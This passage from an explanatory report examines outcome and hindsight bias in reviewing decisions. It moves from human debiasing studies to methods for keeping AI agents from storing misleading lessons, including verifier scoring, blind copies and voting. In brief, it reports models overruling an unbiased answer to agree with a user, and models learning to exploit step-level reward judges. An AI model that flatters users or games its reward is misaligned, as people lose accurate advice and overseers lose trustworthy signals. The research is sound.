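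*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) examines how to divide the testing in a similar search, for programs that coordinate an agent's calls to a language model. A few rough scores were enough to keep the search productive, but it did much worse with none. Choosing the final program had different requirements, and for that the researchers repeatedly dropped the weaker candidates and ran more tests on the rest.

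A search for rules could do the same by running 30 candidates twice each and then running the best five ten more times each. If those five were equally good and σ was 0.05, the winner's score on the new runs would still be about 0.02 too high, so the winner would need a separate final test.

Ye and colleagues recommend several runs and random task orders. For a system that learns as it works, the developer has to repeat the whole sequence of tasks, because each lesson affects how the system does on later tasks. Three passes through WebArena's 812 tasks therefore include 2,436 task attempts but only three independent trials of the memory.

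When fresh runs are too expensive, a developer can correct for the number of candidates. Suppose 30 new rule sets are no different from a well-tested old one. If the developer compares each new set with the old one at 5% significance, there is a 79% chance that at least one will appear to differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.17%. The stricter threshold roughly doubles the number of runs needed to detect a real difference, from 51 to about 103 per option for a gap as wide as the one between Ellery and Zanric.

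Niranjani and colleagues made 18 comparisons, so the corrected threshold for their p-values is 0.0028. They found that at the lowest multiplier, the evolved rules did worse than both the voted rules and no constitution. The first result meets the threshold (p < 0.001), but the second narrowly misses it (p = 0.003).

A developer has to change the conditions on purpose, such as by altering the payoffs or shuffling the tasks, to detect a failure to transfer, which none of these corrections would reveal. A rule to call Ellery every night would pass any number of fresh runs as long as Ellery kept working 84% of the time, but it would fail a test in which Ellery broke down for a week. A rule to call whichever tool had the better recent record could pass both. Simulated tests can cover only the changes someone thought of, and they are weaker evidence about real advice.

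## Decision-quality review and other remedies tested on people

New runs can show whether a rule works, but not whether the decision that prompted it was sound, and many decisions happen only once. So someone has to judge the decision itself. Decision analysts have a method for doing this without relying on the result, and psychologists have tested several ways to reduce a result's influence on reviewers. Some of these helped a little, some had no effect, and one made outcome bias worse.

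### The six elements of a good decision

Decision analysis grew out of work in the 1960s by Howard Raiffa at Harvard and Ronald Howard at Stanford. Analysts define a decision as a commitment of resources that nobody can fully undo. In an example from Howard and Ali Abbas, someone who resolves to diet has not made a decision until they skip their usual dessert. A reviewer can use this definition to set the moment after which new evidence no longer counts. In the export example, that moment is the call to Ellery, because until then the system could have switched to Zanric without losing anything.

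Carl Spetzler, Hannah Winter and Jennifer Meyer describe the method in their book *Decision Quality* (2016). A reviewer checks six elements:

- **Framing:** the right people are working on the right problem.
- **Alternatives:** the options are feasible and differ from one another.
- **Information:** the facts are relevant and reliable, and the uncertainties are stated.
- **Values:** it is clear what the people affected want and how to trade one aim against another.
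- **Reasoning:** the choice follows logically from the options, facts and values.
- **Commitment:** the people who have to act are ready to do so.

An element is good enough when improving it further would not be worth the added effort or expense. The overall score is the lowest of the six scores, not their average, because the weakest element limits the whole decision. For example, excellent reasoning cannot make up for an option nobody thought of.

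Here is how a reviewer might score the call to Ellery out of ten. The last column shows how a reviewer with outcome bias and hindsight bias might score it.

| Element | What the record shows | Before the result | After the error | After the error, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Finish the export with as little rework as possible | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Alternatives | Compared both tools, but had no plan for a failure | 7 | 7 | 4 |
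| Information | 240 runs of each tool, without dates | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Values | Failures waste someone's time; the tools cost the same | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Reasoning | Chose the tool that succeeds more often | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Commitment | Made the call on time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Overall | | 7 | 7 | 4 |

The biased reviewer is right that a plan for failure would have helped. But there was also no such plan on the nights when Ellery worked, so those decisions deserve the same score for alternatives. A reviewer who notices a real weakness only after a failure should mark down the earlier successes that shared it.

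A reviewer can properly change a score if the result leads them to a fact about the decision that the record left out. For example, someone investigating the error might discover that the system had read an outage notice and ignored it. Ignoring the notice would justify a lower score even if the export had succeeded.

Large companies, including Chevron, have adopted the method. This suggests that managers find it useful, but it is not evidence that their reviewers have become less biased.

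### Hiding the result from the reviewer

The surest way to keep a result from changing the scores is to withhold it until the reviewer has finished. Some of the best evidence for this comes from hospital conferences at which a doctor works through a difficult case in front of colleagues before a pathologist reveals the diagnosis. *Hindsight bias* (Dawson, Arkes and colleagues, 1988) studied eight of these conferences. According to an account quoted in Collins's *Hindsight*, the presenter listed five possible diagnoses, and the researchers asked half the audience to estimate the probability of each before the pathologist spoke and the other half to do so afterwards.

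Roughly 30% of the doctors asked beforehand ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with roughly 50% of those asked afterwards. The account describes audience members who learn little from the case because they decide it was easy and criticise the presenter. The finding is more relevant to workplaces than most because these were working doctors at a regular event. However, the researchers measured probability estimates, so the study does not show how much hiding the diagnosis would change ratings of the presenter's decisions.

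*Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes a training exercise for Israeli intelligence officers. The trainees receive reports much like those available before the surprise attack that began the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, changed just enough to disguise their origin, and estimate how likely an attack is. Former officers told Gordon that trainees fail to predict the war year after year, although most Israelis regard it as an obvious intelligence failure.

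Gordon takes this as a sign that the war may have been much less foreseeable than people now believe. That is plausible, but the trainees could also be repeating the mistakes of 1973 because the service still teaches the same methods. If a group makes the same choice without knowing the result, the choice was normal but not necessarily good.

Organisations often open a review only after something has gone wrong, so a reviewer who knows this can infer the result even when it is hidden. Mixing in successful cases prevents this. If a company sent its reviewer all 38 of Ellery's failed runs and 38 successful ones chosen at random, the reviewer could not tell from the request whether any particular run had failed.

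This precaution probably matters most for surprising bad results. Gordon reports some evidence that these results produce the strongest hindsight bias, and organisations also investigate them most often.

### Writing the decision down in advance

A decision record, written before the result is known, lists the options, evidence, probabilities and reasons. Without one, a reviewer has to rely on memory, which the result can distort within an hour.

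Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, asked people to estimate the probability that a given answer to a general-knowledge question was correct. After about an hour of other tasks, he asked them to remember their estimates. People who had not learned the answers remembered 66% of their estimates exactly, while people who had learned them remembered 53%. Among those who had learned the answers, 72% of errors made them look more knowledgeable than they had been.

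One question was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. On average, people gave "Chinese" a 13% chance. Those who later learned that this answer was correct remembered giving it 25%.

Other research also links hindsight bias to forgetting. According to *A retrieval-based approach to eliminating hindsight bias*, people show the bias when they cannot recall their original answers. In their review of the research, Roese and Vohs (2012) report that the bias grows over time. LessWrong's *Hindsight bias* argues for written predictions for a different reason, which is that instructing juries to set aside what they know does not work.

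This evidence supports decision records only indirectly. A record also does little by itself against outcome bias. The students in Baron and Hershey's experiments had the equivalent of a perfect decision record and still rated decisions lower when they turned out badly. A record works best when the result is also hidden.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, tested whether people become overconfident because they seek evidence for their answer and neglect evidence against it. When participants wrote a reason against the answer they had chosen, their confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Writing only a reason in favour did not help. A record of a decision should therefore include the best argument against the choice, which also gives the reviewer something to check.

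Reviewers may also benefit from seeing what the decision maker was looking at. In an eye-tracking experiment, evaluators showed less hindsight bias when they could see where the original viewers had directed their gaze. But a vivid reconstruction can increase the bias. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which a computer animation of a road accident more than doubled hindsight bias compared with text and a diagram.

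### Warnings and reasons for the opposite result

An easier remedy would be to leave the result in the file and warn reviewers about the bias. Fischhoff tested this with 109 people, who saw 27 general-knowledge questions with the correct answers marked and had to respond as they would have without the answers. One group got only these instructions, another was also urged to work as hard as possible, and a third was given an explanation of the bias, an example, and advice on avoiding it.

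| What people had in front of them | Average probability given to the correct answer |
|---|---|
| The question only | 53% |
| The question and answer | 62% |
| The question and answer, with a request for effort | 62% |
| The question and answer, with a warning about the bias | 63% |

The warning made no useful difference. The design was imperfect because people chose their own sessions and the figure for the question alone came from an earlier experiment. But *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*, a later paper, supports this result.

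Asking people to explain how things could have turned out differently has worked better. In a 1977 study, Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had people read about the design of scientific experiments. Those who were told the results found them less surprising, and thought them more likely to be repeated, than people who considered the same results as hypothetical. The bias shrank but did not disappear when people who knew the results were asked to explain how the opposite could have happened. FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records a successful replication with 608 people (d = 0.40), but that figure measures the bias, not the effect of the remedy.

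Arkes and colleagues tried a similar remedy with clinicians in 1988. As Roese and Vohs describe it, the clinicians read a patient's symptoms, considered several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease, and then learned which was correct. Some also had to give a reason why each diagnosis might have been true. Giving reasons again reduced hindsight bias but did not eliminate it. Roese and Vohs cite further support for the remedy from finance, accounting, law and political analysis.

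Fischhoff's warning had included much the same advice. It told people to recall reasons they might have had for the wrong answer and to consider how that answer could have fitted with what they knew. It may have failed because nobody had to write anything down. If so, a review form should have a box for such reasons, since a note encouraging reviewers to think of them may do nothing.

Roese and Vohs recommend that the reviewer give at most two or three reasons why the other result could have happened, because someone who struggles to think of a tenth may take the difficulty as a sign that it was never likely. The alternative doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the actual result. Hirt and Markman (1995) argue in *Multiple Explanation* that explaining any plausible alternative leads people to imagine others as well.

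The question is very easy to answer for the Ellery error, because the log contains 202 examples of how the export could have succeeded. Asking it would be more useful after a success with Zanric, when nobody feels a need to explain the result. But these experiments measured how predictable a result seemed, and a reviewer who regains a fair view of the risk may still show outcome bias.

Training with practice may do more than a warning. *Debiasing Decisions* reports two experiments in which people played a single computer game with personal feedback or watched a video. Two months later, the games still reduced bias by at least 24% and the videos by at least 19%. The training covered other errors, such as confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), so it is unclear whether it would work for outcome bias.

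### Comparing decisions side by side

In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) found that participants gave more weight to results when they judged two people together than when they judged only one. One person's fair intentions led to a bad result, and the other's selfish intentions led to a good result. The researchers had expected the comparison to help participants notice that luck made the difference.

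The pattern held when people handed out rewards and punishments, when they judged whether the person would be worth dealing with again, and when they recommended how to divide money between investment managers. In the last experiment, emphasising intentions before people learned the results helped those who judged both. This is another argument for reviewing a decision before looking at its result.

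Francesca Gino, one of the four authors, denies allegations that she falsified data in other papers. Sezer and Zhang collected and analysed all the data for this one, according to a statement published by Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in papers Gino co-wrote.

Side-by-side comparison can reduce other biases. *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias* (Bohnet, Geen and Bazerman, 2016) found that evaluators who compared candidates directly paid more attention to individual performance and less to gender stereotypes. Both findings may occur because comparison draws attention to whatever is easiest to compare. That may be past performance, which is relevant, when people compare job candidates, but it is probably the outcome when they compare two finished decisions.

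The students in the original outcome-bias experiment saw both results and showed a smaller gap than the people in the replication by Aiyer and colleagues. This need not contradict Sezer's finding, because the students rated one decision twice, while Sezer's participants compared two different people and had no earlier answer to match. A reviewer who wants to use comparison should therefore compare two results of the same decision, rather than Ellery's failure with Zanric's success.

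### Answering for the process or for the results

Organisations can also change what people have to justify. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) defines accountability in terms of who must answer to whom, for what, and with what consequences. People can be made to answer for how they decided (process accountability) or for what happened (outcome accountability).

Laboratory research mostly favoured process accountability. People held accountable for results tended to stick with failing investments and to think less carefully. But most of these experiments lasted a single session and used tasks where good methods reliably brought good results.

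The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which people combined several clues to reach a judgement. Process accountability improved their judgements when each clue could be weighed separately, but not in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others.

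A forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency provided a longer test. From August 2014 to June 2015, 1,850 volunteers estimated the probabilities of events such as a North Korean missile test, answering up to 137 questions each. The researchers gave everyone in the main comparison the same forecasting training and then randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of scoring.

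The researchers scored one group of trained forecasters only on accuracy. A second group received a process score. Half of it was based on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often, and half on how useful other trained forecasters found their written reasons. The researchers told this group that bad luck would not lower their scores. The third group's scores weighted accuracy and process equally.

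The tournament measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance scores 0.125 if it happens and 1.125 if it does not.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings of their reasons that led the reader to change a forecast |
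|---|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Both equally | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

Forecasters held accountable for their process were the least accurate as a group, and they fell further behind on questions that opened later in the season. The researchers suggest that people held accountable for results experimented more and adapted faster. The difference was smaller when forecasters were compared individually, and it appeared overall on only one of the two accuracy measures.

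Forecasters who reported using the training's guidelines more often were more accurate in all three groups, so the training itself was not the problem. A different process score might have worked better, since the tournament tested only one version.

These results are strong evidence against ignoring outcomes altogether, but they do not support judging a decision by a single result. In the 75% example, luck changes the score for one question by one point, which is 20 times the gap between the process and results groups. Averaged over 137 questions, that one-point change shifts a forecaster's score by only 0.007.

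### Evidence from working organisations

Gordon points out that most remedies for hindsight bias come from psychology laboratories, and that researchers have paid little attention to whether these remedies would work elsewhere. The main exception is research on courts, especially on judgements of negligence.

The hospital conferences come closest to a workplace test of hiding results. The Israeli exercise is a working practice, but Gordon knew of it only from former officers' accounts. The tournament tested accountability over many months on real events, but with volunteers whose jobs did not depend on their scores. Clinicians and other professionals have tried the technique of considering the opposite, mostly on prepared cases. The evidence above on warnings and side-by-side comparison comes from experiments, and that for decision records comes from laboratory studies of memory.

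Choosing experienced reviewers is a common but unreliable workplace safeguard. An early analysis of many studies found less hindsight bias among experts, but a larger one in 2004 found no relation between expertise and the bias. Roese and Vohs conclude that expertise helps where people receive clear and frequent feedback, as weather forecasters do. Judges and stockbrokers get feedback that is rarer or harder to interpret.

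### Tidy justifications and mistaken models

The main objection to judging decisions without their results is that the reviewer may reward a good explanation instead of a good choice. Someone who expects this kind of review has a reason to write a persuasive record, cite the approved method, and leave out their doubts.

The tournament somewhat supports this worry. Readers changed their forecasts more often after reading reasons from people held accountable for their process. About 85% of the changes in every group were improvements, and the average improvement was about the same whichever group had written the reasons. The process-accountable group's reasons were therefore more persuasive, but no better or worse as advice.

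A reviewer can also share the decision maker's mistaken beliefs. Suppose both believe that Ellery's failures are independent one-off events, and Ellery then breaks down for a week. A reviewer who never saw the results would approve the call every night because it followed from a seemingly reliable log, and would miss the mistake, which only the failures could reveal.

Both problems are good reasons to use results, but only after the reviewer has scored each decision without seeing its result and locked the score. Once enough results have come in, the organisation can use them together to test the reviewer's standards and the beliefs behind the decisions.

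Comparing how often decisions rated sound and decisions rated poor succeed would test the reviewers' standards. If the true success rates were 84% and 60%, about 51 decisions of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the two groups succeeded equally often over a much larger number of decisions, the reviewers would probably be rewarding something that does not matter, such as neat writing. Reviewers could also score some decisions from the options, evidence and choice, without the written argument. A large drop in the scores would suggest that the argument had influenced them too much.

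To test the beliefs, the organisation would compare the recorded probabilities with what happened. It would need a set of outcomes, because one success or failure cannot show whether an estimate of 84% was right. If 84% is correct and the failures are independent, 240 calls to Ellery will usually produce between about 190 and 213 successes. A count of 168 would be much too low to be due to chance. The organisation would not have to wait for 240 calls if the failures came together, because at that rate seven calls in a row would all fail only about once in 370,000 times.

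It is better to check a reviewer's scores against results by comparing decisions about similar cases. Difficult cases fail more often even when people handle them well, so a reviewer who gives them low scores could appear to have good judgement. If an organisation never carries out the choices its reviewer rejects, it also won't learn whether they would have worked.

Tomasik (2013) makes a similar distinction in *Should We Base Moral Judgments on Intentions or Outcomes?* Judging by results can be the best way to improve performance, but when people have strong prior knowledge or can't use repeated trial and error, it is better to ask whether they chose the option with the highest expected value at the time. The nightly export allows plenty of trial and error over a year. A surgeon deciding about one patient has no such opportunity, but a hospital can still learn from several hundred such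 decisions whether its surgeons and their reviewers estimate the risks correctly.

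## Changing how AI systems write and admit lessons

With a language model, unlike a human reviewer, developers can start a fresh copy that has never seen the result, have several models attempt the same task, or change the instructions for every later review with one edit. Of the remedies below, however, researchers have tested only the changes to the writing instructions on results they knew were due to chance.

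### Two changes to the writing instructions

In the experiment with two tools, Nakayashiki tried two changes to the instructions taken from ReasoningBank. One kept the separate instructions for successes and failures but added a note to both, telling the model to judge, before writing, whether the decision was sound given what was known when it was made. The note warned that a single result does not settle that question and ended with "Recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound given that information."

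The other change replaced the pair with a single instruction for all results. Nakayashiki made the wording of the success instruction neutral and added that the model should say so if nothing about the task needed to change. The model still read the result, so the review was not outcome-blind.

With the original instructions, readers chose the worse tool in 11.6% of runs after a chance failure. The note lowered this to 7.5% and the single instruction to 3.1%. For Ellery and Zanric, the lessons would then cause about 0.3 or 0.1 extra failures per hundred runs instead of about 0.4. These are the worse-tool rates for the six models that the original lessons clearly affected:

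| Model | Original instructions | With the note | Single instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |

The note clearly helped Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. The single instruction clearly helped every model except Mistral Large 4, which neither change helped. Grok did better with the note than with the single instruction, so the best instruction on average may not be the best one for a particular model.

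A model can follow the note and still write a harmful lesson, because it can advise switching tools after an error while still judging the first choice sound. Mistral Large 4 had the note when it wrote one of the lessons that misled a reader at the start of the next run with advice meant for the middle of a run. ReasoningBank's released instructions already tell the model to describe when not to use a memory item, so asking for conditions is evidently not enough to prevent this mistake. Nakayashiki suggests testing lessons that explicitly limit a recovery step to the run where the error occurred.

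The note also competed with the rest of the failure instruction, which still told the model to work out why the run had failed and to prefer recovery procedures. The single instruction dropped that wording, which may be why it did better on average. But it also gave the model the option to change nothing, and the study didn't test either difference alone. Separating their effects would take two more conditions: the original pair of instructions with the option added, and the single instruction without it.

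### Consulting a copy that lacks the information

A model that has read the result may be unable to judge as if it had not. Christian and Mazor found that telling models to disregard race and gender could backfire. They also tested an alternative they call self-blinding, in which they gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns the copy's answer. If the prompt leaves out the biasing information, that information cannot affect the copy's decision.

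The test used 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Each decision came in eight versions that varied the person's race and gender, and a ninth that mentioned neither. The researchers measured how far a model's log-odds of "yes" against "no" in each of the eight versions moved from its log-odds in the ninth.

| What the model received | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
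| Race and gender, with no further instruction | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| The same, with an instruction to ignore them | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer as if it did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| The same, followed by a redacted version to consider alone | 7.25 | 3.81 |

The last row is the most useful for designing a review. A clean version of the case did not restore the blind answer when the full version was still in the conversation. A reviewer that has already seen the result therefore probably needs a fresh session as well as a clean version of the case.

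The models did not use the tool reliably. GPT-4.1 consulted its copy in 24% of cases when told to ignore race and gender, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Its prompts to the copy never stated the person's race or gender, but a third of the prompts it wrote when told to ignore them contained gendered pronouns. When the researchers redacted the prompts properly and supplied the copy's answer, the models mostly followed it, but they sometimes overruled it, including to agree with an opinion the user had expressed.

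The study covered race, gender and users' opinions. It did not test the results of decisions, so we don't yet know whether its method reduces outcome bias. It might, because results are easier to remove than pronouns. An ordinary program can cut a record off at the moment of the decision. For the nightly export, that is just before the call to Ellery returns. In a longer run, the program would have to make a separate cut for each decision, since later steps reveal how earlier ones turned out.

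A blind copy could judge whether calling Ellery was sound, but it could not write a lesson about a fault it had never seen. A developer could pass the copy's verdict to another session that sees the result and writes the lesson. If that session disagreed with the verdict, the system could require it to cite evidence from the result that justified disagreeing.

### Several runs, a separate writer and a unanimous vote

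In most of these systems, the model that did the task also writes the lesson, and nobody checks it before the system stores it. *Beyond Self-Reflection* describes a method called Execute-Distill-Verify that divides the work among three models.

1. **Execute:** two different models each attempt the task twice, without seeing each other's work.
2. **Distill:** a third model, which did not attempt the task, reads all four runs, the task's rules and the feedback from the tools. It picks the strongest run, compares it with the others, and writes candidate lessons that state when they apply.
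3. **Verify:** the two models that did the task separately vote on each lesson, using the same evidence. The system stores a lesson only if both approve.

The researchers then froze the collection of lessons and gave it to a single model. On customer-service tasks not used to write the lessons, the model succeeded 85.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% with no lessons. Lessons that a model wrote by reflecting on one of its own runs hardly helped (76.5%). A version of ReasoningBank that compares four runs by the same model reached 81.1%.

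People who did not know which method had produced each lesson also checked whether lessons from one set of shop tasks endorsed a mistake made in the run. They found that 22% of the lessons from reflection on one run did, compared with 11% of those from the four-run version of ReasoningBank and 5% of those from Execute-Distill-Verify.

Requiring both reviewers to approve each lesson made the collection more accurate, but it also rejected 18% of the correct lessons. Before the vote, 80% of the candidate lessons were correct. One reviewer alone would have rejected 60% of the incorrect lessons and the other 68%, while requiring both to approve rejected 88%.

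If the reviewers' mistakes were independent, both would miss an incorrect lesson about 13% of the time (0.40 × 0.32), which is close to the 12% that got through. Using two different models therefore seems to have kept their mistakes mostly independent, as one would hope. However, the researchers do not report how many lessons these percentages are based on.

Most of the benefit came from the steps before the vote. On the shop tasks, using several runs and a separate writer raised success to 87.1%, from 82.9% with reflection on one run, and the vote added another 1.5 points. The whole process used 1.85 times as many tokens as simple reflection to build the memory.

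Another test measured how much a bad lesson can hurt performance. The researchers chose cases in which the system had retrieved a lesson they knew to be wrong, and ran the same tasks under three conditions, 60 times each. The model succeeded 40% of the time with the wrong lesson, 55% with the lesson removed and 65% with it corrected. Because the researchers picked these cases by hand, the differences are weak evidence about the effect of the average lesson.

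The reviewers are unlikely to detect a lucky success by voting, because they only reread the existing runs. Repeating the task is more promising. If all four runs called Zanric, the chance of at least one failure would be 87%, and a failure would give the writer reason not to trust a single success.

If one run called Zanric and three called Ellery, there is a 24% chance that Zanric works while Ellery fails at least once. The writer may treat Zanric's run as one of the strongest and attribute Ellery's failure to the choice of tool. Four runs are far too few to compare two tools, so the writer would still need the log. Repetition also requires tasks that can be attempted four times without harm, which rules out most of what an AI advisor recommends to people.

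### Scoring a run before storing its lesson

*MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works from a single run. After each task, a language model called the verifier reads the record of the run, the final output and any status the agent could see, such as error messages or test results. It never sees the official answer. It scores the run from 1 to 5 on each of four criteria: whether the task was completed, whether the evidence supports the output, whether the actions were valid, and whether the lesson would apply elsewhere.

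The system converts the marks to a score between 0 and 1:

score = average over the criteria of (mark − 1) / 4

Where possible, it uses the probabilities that the verifier assigned to each mark. For example, a criterion counts as 4.5 if the verifier split the probability evenly between 4 and 5. If the score is near the middle of the scale or the criteria give conflicting results, the verifier may read the run again, looking first for evidence behind the output and then for risks.

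A lesson becomes active only if its run scored at least 0.70 and the system's confidence in the verdict is at least 0.60. Otherwise the system rejects the lesson, holds it provisionally, or may store it as a warning if it came from a failure. A warning must describe something to check and cannot recommend an action. The score stays with the lesson and later affects how often the system retrieves it, whether the system keeps it over a conflicting lesson, and when the system archives it.

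Wang and colleagues tested the system with four models on four sets of tasks, and it had the highest average success in all 16 combinations. Its lead over ReasoningBank was 2.4 to 3.5 points on command-line and software tasks and 5.3 to 7.9 points on one set of web tasks. A simpler version that used the verifier only to admit or reject lessons did worse than the full system every time. With one of the models, success on those web tasks was 50.5% with ReasoningBank, 52.0% with the simpler version and 58.4% with the full system.

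The researchers checked 800 of the verifier's verdicts by hand and found that it had wrongly accepted 60 runs. Later checks kept 38 of the resulting lessons out of active use. Of the other 22, the system retrieved 18, and 12 influenced an action. Six were associated with a later failure.

The system is meant partly to deal with accidental successes, and it can probably recognise some of them. In an example from the paper, an agent edited the first row of a filtered table without checking that it belonged to the right user, and the website confirmed the change. The verifier gave marks of 3, 3, 3 and 2, for a score of 0.44, and the system stored a warning to check the row's identity. The verifier could catch the problem because the missing check was visible in the run.

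A lucky success with Zanric would be much harder to catch. The export finished, the output was right and the call was valid, so the run would earn full marks on three criteria. Even with the lowest mark on the fourth, which is whether the lesson applies elsewhere, it would score 0.75 and pass the first threshold. The low mark might trigger another reading, but none of the four criteria covers whether the agent had a better option.

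Checking the verifier against official results does not test this either, because accepting a lucky success counts as a correct verdict. The researchers checked 51,896 runs this way and found that the verifier wrongly accepted 9.3% of those that had failed.

The rule about warnings helps more after a chance failure. Like the similar rule in *Memory as Belief*, it would exclude the lesson "call Zanric first" but allow a warning against Ellery.

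### Judging each step of a run

A run can score well overall even if it includes a bad decision. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens when AI systems work through hospital cases. They separately rated whether each decision was clinically acceptable and how much harm it could have caused. One unacceptable element, such as a missing urgent test, made the whole decision unacceptable.

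Groups of three annotators with clinical backgrounds rated 300 complete runs, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. In the Chinese hospital's cases, 79% of runs reached an acceptable final diagnosis. The table covers only runs that reached an acceptable final diagnosis.

| Source of the cases | Runs with a potentially harmful decision | Runs with an unacceptable decision |
|---|---|---|
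| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| US hospital | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| Teaching cases | 39.6% | 24.3% |

Most of the successful hospital runs included a potentially harmful decision, meaning one that carried a risk of moderate or severe harm. Only a quarter to a half included a clinically unacceptable decision. The strongest system tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached an acceptable diagnosis in 92% of its runs, but 35% of those runs included a potentially harmful decision. The most common fault was failing to do something urgent. A system that stored every run with a correct diagnosis as an example to follow would therefore also store many bad decisions.

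Judging each step is a good way to find lucky successes, but the results depend heavily on the judge. The language model rated all the decisions and labeled 50% of them potentially harmful, while the clinicians' ratings put the figure at 23.5%. The clinicians also disagreed with one another. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 decisions, and their agreement on which were unacceptable was barely better than chance. A rule-learning system that relied only on the language model's ratings would write many lessons about harmless decisions.

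The researchers also tested what happens after someone points out a mistake. They stopped each of 150 runs at its first apparent error, then continued it with different kinds of feedback.

| Feedback | Error fixed at the next decision | New potentially harmful problem within two decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 16.0% |
| "Reject and reconsider" | 24.8% | 19.7% |
| The problem, the right action and the reason | 73.6% | 30.2% |

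Rejecting a decision without explaining why was almost useless. Full corrections usually fixed the error, but new problems followed them more often. Few of the corrections were themselves dangerous. Chen and colleagues suspect that the systems kept applying corrections that new test results had made out of date, although their evidence is limited. Stored lessons pose a similar risk for longer, because they can stay in use for months after the evidence behind them has changed.

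### Rewards for steps and rewards for answers

Developers training a model face a similar choice between rewarding its final answers and rewarding the steps that led to them. Rewarding final answers, like copying successful runs, can reinforce steps that did not deserve the credit.

In mathematics, faulty reasoning sometimes leads to a correct answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on reasoning steps with feedback on final answers, using school-level problems. Both produced about the same share of wrong answers, but sound reasoning also required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. The researchers' best method reduced the share of correct answers that rested on faulty reasoning from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%.

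Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that training on steps also led to more correct answers. They trained one reward model on people's ratings of individual steps and another on final answers, then used each to pick the best of many attempts at harder problems. The model trained on steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the model trained on final answers.

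Not all later developers have followed this path. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that it had trained its reasoning model mainly on whether final answers were correct. It had tried rewarding individual steps but found them hard to define and judge, and the model could learn to exploit whatever judged them. The 2026 results on agents are also mixed, as the RSI-Dojo comparison of selecting runs by behaviour and by result showed.

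Running several continuations from the same step, as MAGMA-GEN does, needs no judge and averages out some of the luck. But four continuations after a call to Zanric would still all succeed 13% of the time.

Rewarding each step that agrees with the final answer can favour decisions based on information that was not yet available. In a side experiment, Chen and colleagues gave five systems the complete hospital record at every step, including test results from later days. The systems' working diagnoses matched the final diagnosis in 90.9% of decisions, up from 87.4%, but the share of decisions that the language-model judge found defensible on the evidence available at the time fell from 69.7% to 41.9%.

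### Whether the remedies also block useful lessons

A model that never changed its advice would learn nothing from bad luck, but it would not learn from diagnostic results either. Nakayashiki acknowledges that the study cannot rule out this problem. Every failure in the study was temporary, so staying with the better tool was always the right response.

The note's wording is a concern because it treats two questions as one. Suppose Ellery's operator shuts the service down permanently, and the system finds out when its call fails. The call was sound given what the system knew, so a model following the note literally would not recommend a different action, even though the next run should use Zanric. A better version would have the model consider separately whether the decision was sound at the time and whether the result has revealed anything that should change the next decision.

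The other remedies could have the same problem. A blind copy has no information showing that the service has closed. In Execute-Distill-Verify, if a new fault appeared in only one of the four runs, a reviewer might reject a correct lesson about it as poorly supported. The 18% of correct lessons that the vote discarded may have included lessons of this kind, but the researchers did not break them down by type.

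An experiment could check by extending Nakayashiki's tasks to cases in which the right response differs:

| Earlier result | Right first choice for the next run |
|---|---|
| Ellery fails with a temporary error, and failures are independent | Ellery |
| Zanric succeeds by luck | Ellery |
| Ellery returns a message that the service has closed | Zanric |
| Ellery fails three times in a row, and there was a 1% chance of a breakdown beforehand | Zanric |

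Models would write lessons from these results using the original instructions, the note, or a version of the note with the two questions separated. The single instruction should be tested with and without the option to change nothing, which would also show which of its two changes helped.

Some of the readers should receive only the lesson and the older log, without the latest result or any statement that both tools are working. Otherwise they would see that Ellery had closed and would switch regardless of what the lesson recommended.

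The researchers would then count needless switches and missed switches separately. If the original instructions led to the right switch 95% of the time and a remedy lowered this to 85%, about 137 tasks per instruction would usually be enough to detect the drop, and Nakayashiki's study had 256. The researchers could also test Execute-Distill-Verify and MemGuard on the same cases by counting how many lessons of each kind they store.

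Missed switches could easily matter more than needless ones. If each needless switch lasts for one run, the single instruction would prevent about 0.3 failures per hundred runs of the nightly export. Suppose Ellery breaks down once in every hundred runs. Each run in which the system stays with the broken tool adds an average of 0.6 failures, because Zanric would have worked 60% of the time. If the instruction delayed the switch by an average of just over half a run per breakdown, the added failures would cancel out those it prevents.

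## What evidence an AI advisor's rule should need

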